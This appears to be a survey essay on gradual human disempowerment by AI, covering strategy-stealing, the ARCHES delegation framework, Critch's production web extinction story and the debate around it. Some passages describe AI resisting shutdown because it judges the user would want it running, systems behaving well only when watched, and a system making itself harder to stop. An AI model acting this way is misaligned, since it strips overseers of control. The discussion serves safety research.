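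Clarke left open how bad the final state would be. The possibilities he gave ranged from slow extinction to lives much better than today's but without much of what the future could have offered. In a footnote, he worried that Part I might happen even if intent alignment were satisfactorily solved, and left the question for another time. His first four obstacles partly support that worry, because none of them requires an AI system to resist its principal. A ministry that has lost its trained staff would struggle to stop using even a faithful system, though such a system would help train new staff if the minister asked.

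## 2019: the argument that people with aligned AI can keep their share of influence

In September 2019, six months after describing what happens if intent alignment fails, Christiano considered a world in which most people have AI systems that work for them but some AI is unaligned. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) supposes that unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. Christiano hoped that people would then, on average, decide how at least 99 percent of the universe's resources are used.

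It isn't obvious that people with aligned AI would keep their share of influence, because an unaligned AI has an easier task. It already has definite goals, while people are still working out what they want and need to keep their options open. Christiano answered that people can gather flexible influence, meaning money, computing power and other resources whose use they can decide later. His strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the distant future, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence.

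The name comes from game theory. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. John Nash showed in the 1940s that the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If she had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it and then follow her strategy himself, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

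Wei Dai worried that a rival's plans might be too obscure for an aligned AI to observe or understand. Christiano replied that the aligned AI would use the same procedure for finding plans that the rival had used. He didn't imagine the aligned AI watching its rival and copying its moves.

### Taylor's symmetry argument

Christiano based the step from equal strategies to equal shares on an earlier post by Jessica Taylor, *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Taylor describes a game in which each player chooses an action and receives a share, and the shares always add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. The shares may depend on facts about the world that no player knows.

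Suppose there are 100 players, one an unaligned AI and the other 99 people who each choose their actions by the same method as the AI, independently of one another. Nothing distinguishes the AI from the others, and the shares add up to 1, so each player expects 1/100. The 99 people together expect 99/100, whatever the unknown facts turn out to be. More generally, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total. It can do this by splitting into k − 1 groups, each as large as the rival coalition, and having each group copy the rival.

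For this to work, only the members of each small group have to act together, as the members of the rival coalition do, so people don't need to be better organized than the AI. This matters because, as Taylor notes, a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. A coalition with 60 percent of the players can form only one group as large as its 40 percent rival, so the theorem guarantees it only half the total. A commenter reported that this guarantee can't be improved, because in some games a coalition with almost two-thirds of the players can get no more than half. Minorities have no useful guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, every player names a number, and only those who name the most popular number share the prize. Any majority that secretly agrees on a random number takes nearly everything. So if unaligned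 AI held most of the world's resources, people might copy its strategy perfectly and still end up with almost nothing.

The theorem also doesn't cover how the 99 percent is divided among people. If a few owners hold nearly all of it, they can keep it, and everyone else will still have very little.

### Whether the world resembles the game

The argument assumes that there is a fixed total to divide, that strategies work equally well for everyone, and that people know how their rival chooses its actions. Taylor called the last assumption a major problem, because the best way to gain resources depends on where you are and what you have. A group that owns farmland can't copy an AI that grows rich by raising the fees at its port. It would have to copy something more general, such as the AI's way of turning whatever it owns into more wealth, and Taylor saw no obvious way to infer that from the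 AI's behavior.

Christiano thought the difficulty was manageable for most ways of gathering resources, since an aligned AI can do what an unaligned one does but send the money to a different bank account. Some strategies, such as dealing mainly with people who share your values, depend on the size of the group, so a majority can copy them from a minority but not the other way around. He was less sure about maneuvers in something like a parliament, where obscure rules might favor one set of values in a way that others can't imitate. People might then need to be able to set up a different parliament.

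He also thought that the total is roughly fixed in the very long run, with extinction as the main exception, because what civilization can eventually achieve depends mostly on distant stars. Present decisions might change the date when anyone reaches them by a few decades, which is very little compared with a star's lifetime. He expected groups with different aims to find bargains that avoid waste, but Dai doubted that coordination would be so easy. Dai also pointed out that flexible influence loses much of its value if people have to make some momentous decisions quickly, before they know what they want.

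### When some goals are easier to serve

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and considered a failure of AI alignment the most important. If people can build powerful AI only when its goal is to make paperclips, then building powerful AI is a good strategy only for people who want paperclips. Solving alignment would remove that problem but leave most of the others. Lukas Finnveden later sorted the list by cause in a comment under the post. Several of the failures arise because some goals are easier to pursue than others, even when every AI system is faithful.

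Institutions are one example. Christiano had already warned that organizations favor easily measured goals and that the groups that do so may also be the most effective, so society might end up pursuing something like a long-run version of those measures. He thought this was a real problem but a smaller one than AI alignment. He argued that a company with 10,000 employees may be much smarter than any one person, but it passes most of its influence on to its workers and shareholders as wages and dividends. When it behaves badly, it is usually because influential people want the money. He thought bureaucracies, which may seem to serve nobody's wishes, were poor at defending themselves and gathering resources.

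He expected institutions to remain weaker than people over the medium term, but added that he would worry about them more if AI alignment weren't an issue. The pension fund and the ministry are in that situation, where alignment isn't an issue. His reassurance about companies also depends partly on the wages they pay, so it would weaken if AI systems replaced their employees.

Simple goals may also make cooperation easier. Two AI systems with different but precisely stated goals might agree on an exact compromise and run a joint project very efficiently. People who want to keep their options open can't do this as easily, because they have to agree on who will control the proceeds later. The 99 percent might therefore fail to form 99 groups that work as well as the AI's coalition. Christiano thought people had adequate remedies. They could divide the proceeds fairly, or let members vote to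 forbid certain uses. They could also hold a lottery for control of the whole sum and bargain over its use before the draw. He expected such arrangements to work best among people who trust each other or want similar things.

It is also easier to persuade people of some values than others. Christiano credited Dai with emphasizing this danger, and gave the example of an ideology that tells people to maximize the complexity of the universe. If it's easier to convince people of this than of something subtler, its supporters can gain influence through persuasion in a way that others can't copy. This could happen even before AI is powerful. Christiano was willing to accept many changes of mind that come from good arguments, but not those produced by a brute-force search for whatever words would convert people.

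Christiano was less worried about the ordinary drift of values between generations, although he thought this was the clearest way the assumption had failed in the past. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the future could do little to secure them, but if he trusted his descendants to decide, he only had to wait. Christiano largely trusted future generations in the same way, though he would trust them less if genetic engineering changed what people want.

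### When people are the weak point

An AI that serves people has to keep them alive, partly because they want to live and partly because they haven't finished deciding what they want. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't have to, so it can gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague or destroy the ecosystems people depend on. But people could have the advantage instead, since machines rely on complex infrastructure of their own. Christiano thought people could survive even an extreme version of this threat by putting themselves in cold storage and being revived later. He added that this almost certainly wouldn't be necessary, and that most people would hate a world where it was.

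Attackers can change what people want instead of killing them. If an AI's goal is to do whatever Paul wants, anyone who can manipulate Paul can redirect the AI, however faithful it is. Paul can protect himself by talking to others only under strict controls, but he may be unwilling to live that way. Christiano thought people would accept physical isolation from danger much more readily than isolation from each other.

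### Threats, risks and savings

Taylor's argument fails if players can destroy part of the total. Suppose 99 percent of the world wants X and 1 percent wants Y, and the Y group threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. Christiano thought the majority couldn't copy this strategy. It would be risking its own 99 percent to gain at most 1 percent more. He was unsure how serious the problem was, but could imagine it being a big deal.

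Groups that care little whether the world ends can also use profitable technologies that others consider too dangerous. Christiano didn't think this mattered much, because causing extinction on purpose seemed much easier than causing it by accident. Dai replied that some people do want to end all life, for example to stop suffering, and could build AI for that purpose. Finnveden added that small groups have less reason to pay for shared protection against extinction, although they benefit from it just as much. They could leave the cost to the majority and spend their own money on growing.

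People also want things other than influence over the distant future. If the AI invests all of its 1 percent while people invest only a tenth of their 99 percent, the AI's share of everything invested is

1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%

instead of 1 percent. If people invested half, the AI would have about 2 percent. Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage that wouldn't change the basic argument, and thought the majority might win some of it back by taxing savers. A more lasting problem is that people may have scruples about how they acquire resources. A ruthless competitor could then keep pulling ahead unless the majority agreed to stop it.

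Dai called the treatment of savings "too glib", arguing that if people would decide after more thought that they should have cared much more about the distant future, even a one-time loss could mean losing much of what they would have valued. Christiano was also worried about people not understanding or caring about the long term. He was particularly concerned that they might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and said this probably belonged on his list. People would then lose influence voluntarily, without being outcompeted.

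Still, Christiano concluded that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, while thinking about the exceptions one at a time. The assumption gave alignment researchers a more modest target, because an AI wouldn't have to know what a good future looks like if it could help people keep their influence until they had worked that out. He also noted that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. This reply is strong when the threat is a small group of unaligned systems, but weaker when the threat comes from institutions that the majority runs and profits from.

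Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that people who had solved alignment, held 99 percent of resources and didn't fight among themselves would probably keep their share. He was less sure how the world would reach that position, since he mostly worried about people deploying AI without having solved alignment. Critics of the 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" later relied on the assumption that people with aligned AI can keep their share of influence when they discussed a world where alignment has been solved.

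### Wei Dai's objection

Dai's main objection was that an aligned AI might be worse at long-term planning than an unaligned one. Christiano was trying to design AI that serves its user's short-term preferences, including the preference to be able to correct it or switch it off. Researchers call an AI that accepts such correction corrigible. An unaligned AI plans directly for its long-term goal, and may do so with superhuman skill. If the aligned AI leaves long-term planning to its user, the user will overlook things that matter, such as a strategic location or a technology that takes years to develop, and an AI that respects the user's judgment will neglect them too.

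Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. You may know that your opponent is getting better positions, but you can't do the same unless you let your own program choose all your moves.

Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something like making the user money and keeping the user in control of it, or acquiring influence that the user could use later. He didn't mean an instruction to start a car company. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier essays had used much narrower examples, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano used the term narrowly when arguing that his systems would be safe and broadly when arguing that they could compete.

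Christiano then distinguished between the preferences a person expresses now and those he would have on reflection. A user who wants to stay in control of his company may be unable to tell whether he still is, so his AI has to go by what he would conclude if he understood the situation. Similarly, he may want his AI to gather resources that will serve his long-term goals without knowing which ones will. Christiano explained that the narrow systems in the earlier essays were steps in training. The finished AI would learn from an even smarter one that could already identify which resources were worth having.

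This answers the chess example, but only by giving the AI a lot of discretion. Dai described an AI that resists its user's attempts to switch it off because it concludes, rightly or wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that whether such an AI is corrigible depends on what people would want on reflection. He suggested that developers might require it to always accept correction as a safeguard, but he didn't work out how much less competitive this would make it.

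It also remained unclear how to find out what a person would want on reflection. The commenter riceissa observed that reflection is supposed to change people's minds, so a user may well be unhappy with an AI that follows the preferences he would have after reflecting. Christiano answered that he meant the person's actual preferences, and that some idealized process of reflection was the best way he knew to find them. He admitted that any particular process could fail, for example by making the person more selfish. For the pension fund manager, this leaves open whether her system should keep raising returns as she asks or protect some lasting influence that she would value if she thought about it longer.

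### Measuring whether an AI serves all goals equally well

Dai had also noticed that people used "strategy-stealing assumption" in two senses. Some meant only that people can gain as much flexible influence as an unaligned AI, while others also meant that keeping this influence would lead to an acceptable future. In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a third sense, which describes a single AI system or training method instead of the whole world. *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* starts with a training method that can produce an AI for any goal, and compares how well the resulting systems pursue different goals.

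To make the comparison fair, he measures how selective an AI is. Imagine ranking every possible action by how well it serves a goal U, and then choosing at random from the best fraction q. The smaller q is, the better the choice. For an AI system M, let q* be the smallest fraction for which this random choice does at least as well as M. The system's optimization power, in bits, is

power = −log₂ q*

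An AI that does as well as a random choice from the best eighth of actions has 3 bits, and one that does as well as a random choice from the best 1/1,024 has 10. The method is compatible with strategy-stealing if this number varies little across the goals people might want to pursue. The measure makes easy and difficult goals comparable because it depends only on how close the AI gets to the top of the ranking. The result also depends on which actions count as typical before the ranking, and Hubinger suggested giving more weight to simple ones.

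Hubinger's example is an AI that tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, tells it to. Pichai wants Google to make money, and presumably also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI has 10 bits of power for making money and 3 for improving the world. If Pichai gives it a lot of influence so that Google can profit, his other aims may lose out without his realizing it. Hubinger concluded that compatibility with strategy-stealing is largely separate from intent alignment, at least in a naive version.

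Hubinger added that Pichai might have to hand over the influence anyway, because Google has to compete with companies that use similar systems. He would then be in the same position as the pension fund manager, even if his AI had warned him about losing influence.

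## 2020 and 2021: many principals, many AI systems and the production web

Christiano had asked whether people with aligned AI could hold their own against a few unaligned systems. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, worried more about the combined effect of the aligned systems on the world. In the podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Future of Life Institute, 2020), he compared the danger to air pollution, which people add to although none of them wants it, as with Alexander's polluted lake. Critch thought AI was most likely to destroy humanity through side effects like these.

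### Four kinds of delegation

Critch and David Krueger, then at the Mila institute in Montreal, had set out a framework for such problems in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which discusses twenty-nine research directions that might make human extinction less likely. Extinction is a narrower subject than disempowerment, since people could lose all their influence and live on, but the route *ARCHES* describes starts with a loss of control. It calls AI technology prepotent if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and humanity could not stop it even if everyone agreed to try. Many limited systems acting together could be prepotent. Critch and Krueger expect prepotent AI to lead to human extinction by default, because humans can live only within a narrow range of physical conditions and machines can tolerate far more.

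"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, is about delegation more than alignment. They argue that it is fairly clear what it means for one AI system to be aligned with one person, but much less clear when several people disagree. To delegate well, people have to understand the system, tell it what to do and be able to take back control if either fails. The framework has four cases: one person and one AI system, one person and several systems, several people and one system, and several people and several systems.

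In single-single delegation, one person delegates to one AI system, much as a chief executive, Alice, delegates to an employee, Bob. Alice needs to know what Bob can do, explain what she wants and be able to revoke his access, for example by cancelling his building pass. An institution can take Alice's place if it is united enough to act like one person, though Critch and Krueger don't settle how to tell whether it is.

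Single-multi delegation might involve a company with many AI systems. It may be safe to switch off any one of them but dangerous to switch off all of them at once. Similarly, a hospital can manage if one doctor is off sick, but not if they all are.

In multi-single delegation, a committee might oversee one powerful AI system. A member who thinks the committee should shut it down may be afraid to say so, because if the others vote against her and the system finds out about the proposal, it could make itself harder to stop.

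Two self-driving cars that meet on a road, each with a passenger, are an example of multi-multi delegation. Each car has to accommodate the other while protecting its own passenger well enough that she remains a customer. Thousands of cars could all do this and still cause a traffic jam.

Critch and Krueger expect the simpler cases to turn into the one with many principals and many AI systems. Outsiders will want a say in any powerful system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also want to sell copies, and competitors will imitate it. A breakthrough in single-single delegation could therefore do harm if companies released many systems serving different clients before anyone understood how those systems would interact.

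It is uncertain whether people would cope. Critch and Krueger point out that governments agreed in 1987 to ban the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. But they mention the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when competing trading algorithms caused a sudden collapse in share prices. They make no prediction and recommend preparing early. The ozone case is less reassuring if AI speeds up the economy so much that people don't have 14 years to respond.

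Another of their examples shows how someone can give up her role through a series of sensible decisions. Alice, now a small-business owner, writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire firms that specialize in search rankings, so she lets one design the blog's layout. When she still falls behind, she lets it choose her headlines, and eventually it writes all her posts. Critch and Krueger want researchers to look for roles in which nobody would have a reason to replace a person with an AI system. The only certain example they offer is a game that pays the player for being human.

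### Why Critch expected companies to solve single-single alignment

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch gave his own priorities among the research directions that he and Krueger had left unranked. He thought companies would pay for most of the work on single-single alignment, because they can't sell a powerful system that doesn't do what customers want. He counted Netflix's public contest to improve its film recommendations as alignment research.

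Companies have much less reason to work on problems that none of them is responsible for. Critch compared these to a patient getting a huge bill because nobody obtained her insurer's approval before her appointment. The doctor, the office staff or the patient could have checked, and no one in particular is to blame. He expected AI companies to work hard on dangers the public would blame them for, and to neglect failures of coordination between companies, industries or countries. He thought they would solve some multi-multi problems too, but for profit rather than to prevent extinction.

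Critch also thought that solving single-single alignment would leave less time for everything else, because it would allow powerful AI to leave the laboratory and enter the economy. His concern resembled alignment researchers' long-standing complaint that AI was becoming more capable before anyone knew how to align it. He accepted that single-single research could help with the larger problem, just as a builder who plans to use clay needs to understand clay.

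His argument about companies works best for failures that customers can see. A company will lose business if its software books the wrong flights. But in Christiano's 2019 story, an investor's advisers manipulate her into believing that her money has changed the world, so she is satisfied with their service. Companies might therefore solve only the visible part of single-single alignment, leaving the rest and the multi-multi problems unsolved.

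### Which research would help most

In November 2020, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) gave each of ten existing fields scores out of 10. Critch called the scores entirely subjective. He defined existential safety as preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad.

| Research area | Simplest case it applies to | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
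|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability: holding people and institutions responsible for what their AI does | Many people, many systems | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability: making an AI system's reasoning understandable | One person, one system | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice: using algorithms to make group decisions | Many people, one system | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | Many people, one system | 6 | 3 | 2 |
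| Human-robot interaction | One person, one system | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Avoiding side effects | One person, one system | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations: the theory of how agents make decisions | No people, one system | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning: training several AI systems together by rewarding them | No people, many systems | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning: teaching AI what people want | One person, one system | 1 | 1 | 0 |
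| Robustness to changed conditions | No people, one system | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Preference learning is close to the center of alignment research, but Critch expected companies to use it mainly to sell things. He thought contributions to alignment were generally unhelpful to existential safety, apart from what researchers learned by making them. He expected these contributions to speed up the release of powerful systems and give governments less time to agree on treaties.

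He gave higher scores to research that could help people govern AI. A company can resist a proposed law by claiming that nobody knows how to comply with it. That claim is a bit easier to make if the necessary technique is still ten years away than if researchers have already published it. Researchers can therefore make a law more likely to pass by solving the technical problem before politicians ask for it.

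Critch expected computational social choice to matter most after an "alignment revolution", when many people would have powerful AI that did what they wanted. He thought events would then move too fast for people to follow, and society would need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. He thought leaving the design of these algorithms to future AI systems would be a terrible idea, because people would be less able to tell whether the systems' answers made sense.

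Part of his concern was about scale. Suppose people carry out some operation with AI a million times, and each one independently has a probability p of avoiding disaster. To be 55 percent sure of avoiding disaster every time, they need

p^1,000,000 = 0.55, so p ≈ 0.9999994

Each operation has to be 99.99994 percent safe, and a thousand successful tests are far too few to show that. But this calculation treats every operation as a separate risk, so it is also a reason to make individual systems more reliable.

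In a later comment under the post, Critch wrote that giving everyone an AI system aligned with its user might only bring a destructive outcome sooner. He wanted systems that would also fit into society, for example by letting outsiders see that they were fair. He thought if humanity failed, the most likely cause would be something other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

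### The production web

In March 2021, Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gave his first detailed account of how such a failure might end in extinction. His main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that is good at both language and planning. Competing software companies use it to build management assistants, which study a firm's finances, messages and working relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software direct their staff. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives.

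The most automated firms can negotiate faster than the others, and they begin trading with one another. They include builders, utilities, suppliers of materials, and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything, and together they form a "production web" that can run without outside companies. One firm then develops software that can do engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their human workers and given them very generous retirement packages.

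People can now buy plenty of goods at very low prices. But human-run banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies, so regulators can learn little by auditing them. Each firm is roughly trying to maximize production in its industry, but its real objective is hidden in a vast network of numbers that training adjusted until the firm became productive. Worried board members can't tell whether their own companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". It is also hard to win a case against the companies, because competition law depends on harm to consumers, who seem to be doing very well.

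Eventually everyone realizes that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then people rely on the firms for basic needs, and the firms' facilities are well defended. The firms no longer need to keep people happy, and less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

Critch then retells the story with the roles changed. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep the firms as customers, and governments demand detailed reports on the firms' activities. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries have to follow or decline. By the time people ask for a shutdown, a government could carry it out only by fighting a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

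A faster version starts with programs that make business deals on their own and earn a digital currency. One of them buys up real estate companies, and by the end of the first year it is building 100,000 free houses a day. It gives homeowners cars and yachts so they won't call for regulation. Early in the second year, three of the programs begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and this version, like the others, ends in extinction.

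He also describes a war between two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons. In one version, each country's system retaliates automatically if it detects an attack. In the other, people make the final decision but have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. In both versions, a single false alarm can kill everyone. Better detectors would help, and so would ending the mutual threats.

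### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

Critch says these stories share what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), which tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up. Different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up.

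One can test for a RAAP by imagining that any agent is replaced and asking whether the process would continue. The pension fund described earlier seems to pass this test, since new managers would face the same pressure from rival funds. Critch acknowledged that Alexander's essay on multipolar traps had already described the same kind of problem. He himself emphasized how easily one agent can take over another's part.

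Critch thought a RAAP probably keeps going because something corrects departures from it, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. In the production web, competition does this by rewarding faster producers and eliminating slower ones, including people. His variations show that the story doesn't depend on which jobs disappear first or on whether banks adapt. They are weaker evidence that a real economy would behave this way, because he wrote every version and kept the competitive pressure in all of them.

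He suggested reducing that pressure and making sure that the agents themselves strongly prefer not to marginalize or kill people. He considered both remedies valuable and arguably necessary, but thought that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies would not be enough. Doing so might even be harder than changing the structure they operate in, just as it can be easier to persuade the whole group to skip the restaurant than to persuade one person to stay behind. He did not say how much competition would be tolerable. He also thought some RAAPs could protect people, such as a market in which regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

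Critch advised more AI researchers who worry about extinction to study these processes and how to make them safe. He suggested starting with multi-agent systems and multi-agent reinforcement learning, where researchers already study how alliances form and how groups exhaust shared resources. Four months earlier, he had given multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 out of 10 for helpfulness, because companies might use it to run fleets of machines that cooperate with one another and exclude people. But he had given it 6 for educational value, and he now recommended it mainly as a field to learn from. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he had said that anyone undecided between making AI more transparent and working on delegation by many people should choose delegation.

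People replied to the March post immediately, and the main dispute was whether a production web could form if each company's AI did what its owners wanted.

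## 2021: the dispute over whether aligned AI would prevent the production web

Critch posted the story of the production web on March 31, 2021. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, objected in the comments that the companies' AI systems weren't serving their own users and owners. She thought this was an ordinary alignment failure in each system, and couldn't see why the story called for a new kind of technical research.

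Kosoy saw other reasons why a world with many AI systems might need such research. Systems that serve different people faithfully might still end up like Alexander's fish farmers, each making the others worse off. Aligned systems might also have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, so they could bear only a small alignment tax. But she didn't find these problems in Critch's description of the companies. Critch replied that he had meant the first problem, and that he was recommending existing fields, such as fairness and multi-agent learning, rather than a new one.

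### Why would a faithful firm let its owners starve?

Christiano asked Critch to explain the story one firm at a time. He didn't see why a company would maximize production if it was aligned with its shareholders, who want dividends they can spend. He expected that an aligned firm, like its rivals, would automate everything and join the network of trades, and that it would produce about as efficiently as they did. He wanted to know when the firm would begin using its resources against its shareholders' interests, or lose the ability to pay them.

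This is the strategy-stealing argument applied to companies. Christiano accepted that competition forces firms to produce and save a lot, but said this doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. At the end of the story, the machines still get their factories and electricity while people run out of oxygen. Christiano similarly argued that aligned machines would put the same effort into securing oxygen for people.

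One commenter doubted that firms serve their shareholders even now, since a company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives or by destroying another company whose shares she also owns. Christiano's standard was stricter than share price. He meant real resources delivered to shareholders. But the poisoning example is still a problem for his argument if a firm's AI takes its instructions from the board. Suppose a woman owns a millionth of the company and the pollution costs her $1,000. Her share of the extra profit may be a few dollars, so she would vote to stop the pollution, while shareholders who live elsewhere would vote to continue. An AI can therefore follow the board faithfully and still harm her. This conflict between shareholders wouldn't explain the end of Critch's story, though, because running out of oxygen harms all of them.

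### The automated chief executive

Critch answered with a more detailed example. A company's automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct it when its decisions aren't quite what they want. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors increasingly tell the chief executive to act without consulting them. It may warn them that its decisions will then match their wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. Their companies gradually drift away from what people value.

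In this example, the directors make the choice themselves, and nobody deceives them. Critch described the chief executive as "highly aligned" with the board because it follows the instruction to go faster. He concluded that an additional researcher would do more good by working out how companies and countries could bargain their way out of such situations than by making alignment easier. He granted, however, that easier alignment would reduce the temptation to skip the meetings.

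Christiano thought the automated chief executive was plainly misaligned. He called keeping someone "locally happy" while drifting from what they really want "a paradigm example of being misaligned." In his view, a system that takes your property and won't give it back when you ask is misaligned, even if daily supervision could have prevented the theft. So is a system that behaves well only when you can check and knows that its other actions will lead to your death. He said alignment research is meant to prevent exactly these failures.

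His reply is convincing about the end of the story, because a faithful chief executive would know that its directors want to breathe even if it never met them. Without meetings, it would probably make more mistakes about things they had never discussed, such as whether they would accept a lower dividend to save a factory town. Those mistakes could add up to a country that nobody would have chosen. But Critch needed to explain why the mistakes would keep accumulating after the directors had noticed them and asked for a change.

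Another commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano might be imagining different kinds of check-in. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it was probably only slightly misaligned, as Critch thought, but if the correction takes a large part of the effort that training took, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter called Critch's hope "Safety via Constant Vigilance", meaning that people could manage systems that are honest but aim at slightly wrong targets if competition left enough time to supervise them. On this reading, Christiano thought fixing the systems would nearly always be easier.

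A third commenter asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't solve the bargaining problem themselves. Each could warn its board where the acceleration was leading, propose an agreement, and then approach the other companies, which would be getting similar advice. Kosoy also thought that people with aligned AI could ask it to design more cooperative AI. She argued that even an uncooperative system would have reason to make itself cooperative if it saw some chance that others would do the same. She found it plausible that solving single-single alignment would also solve cooperation, but wanted more research before relying on it. Christiano agreed with Critch that an aligned system wouldn't automatically be good at bargaining.

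### Yes or no, or a matter of degree

Critch thought that he and Christiano were using the word "aligned" differently. He took Christiano to mean a property that a system either has or lacks. He himself meant a quantity that research can increase but probably never raise to its maximum, and he considered it unsafe to treat a number close to 1 as if it were exactly 1. If you multiply 1 by itself a million times, you still have 1, but

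0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

or about 4 in 10⁴⁴, which is practically zero.

How much this matters depends on what the 0.9999 measures. Suppose it is the chance that a decision is acceptable, and a company's AI makes a million independent decisions. It should make about a hundred bad ones. If these are badly written contracts and late deliveries, the company will survive them, and an AI that is trying to help will help fix them. The tiny chance of getting every decision right measures the danger only if a single bad decision is enough to cause a catastrophe. Small errors could also be dangerous if they all pushed in the same direction, but then they wouldn't be independent, and it would be wrong to multiply the chances.

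Critch allowed that a system aligned well enough at the start might become steadily more aligned, and that people could reasonably call such a system "aligned" without qualification. But he doubted that this would work from a wide range of starting points, and he suspected that it would depend on the surrounding society, including how other people bargained with the system's users.

Christiano accepted that alignment is a matter of degree, and thought even a single number was too simple to describe it, but said this didn't affect his objection. In his view, the systems in Critch's story could do much better for their principals, know this, and don't care. He therefore considered them very misaligned, and thought the story was risky exactly to the extent that they were misaligned.

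One commenter described how a small flaw in alignment could have a large effect. In the example, two AI systems each give 90 percent of the weight in their goals to human values and 10 percent to controlling resources. Their training has taught them to settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own behavior. If the only such equilibrium is ruthless competition that makes the Earth uninhabitable, the two nearly aligned systems will bring about that outcome. The commenter also gave two reasons to doubt this outcome. An AI that chooses actions by predicting what people would approve of wouldn't act this way, because people wouldn't approve. Systems that bargain so badly might also cripple each other before gathering enough resources to ruin the planet.

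### The savings calculation

Critch feared that companies or groups that only want more resources would outcompete those with other aims, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano replied by estimating how quickly this would happen. He said that if someone saved 95 percent while everybody else saved 99 percent, that person's share of the world would fall by about half as the economy grew 10,000-fold.

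The exact figure depends on how saving works. Suppose first that people reinvest once per round, that the 99 percent and 95 percent are fractions of everything they own, and that the economy doubles each round. Growing 10,000-fold takes about 13.3 doublings, so you keep

(0.95 / 0.99)^13.3 ≈ 0.58

of your original share, a fall of 42 percent. If growth is continuous and people save a fraction of their income as it arrives, you keep

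10,000^(−0.04 / 0.99) ≈ 0.69

which is a fall of 31 percent. Christiano's "about half" was therefore somewhat too high under either assumption, and the correction strengthens his argument. Your wealth would also have grown about 5,800-fold in the first case and 6,900-fold in the second.

Competition of this kind therefore has only a weak effect on people who spend slightly more than their rivals. The effect is also slow if growth is slow. The economy would take about 310 years to grow 10,000-fold at 3 percent a year, but only 20 years at the speed in Hanson's model, where output doubles every 18 months. Another 10,000-fold increase would take away another 31 percent of your remaining share.

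The result is different if people save much less than their rivals. Christiano put the world's current savings rate at 25 percent. If people kept saving at that rate while others saved 99 percent, the continuous version of the calculation would leave them with about a thousandth of their original share. His argument therefore depends on people saving far more than they do now. He thought this would be easy because keeping everyone safe and comfortable would cost little compared with the output of a rapidly growing economy. Someone who earns $1 million and spends $50,000 saves 95 percent. He added that taxes usually transfer much more than this from high savers to low savers. Countries with low taxes might gain on the others, but he thought this would happen even more slowly, and that war was a much faster way to lose property.

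Competition for customers works faster than competition through saving. If a pension fund's managers accept lower returns, their clients can leave within a year. But the clients keep their money and still decide how to spend the proceeds, so the calculation suggests that they could remain wealthy in an economy full of automated companies. It doesn't cover other ways they lose influence, such as when fund managers stop listening to them about how companies should treat people.

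Critch agreed that keeping humans alive would be only a very small disadvantage in the long run, but he thought that in the early years a company or country could gain a larger advantage by ignoring human values. A later reviewer of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* doubted that competition would be so effective even in the early years, because big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to the changes.

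### Why would people who only want power win?

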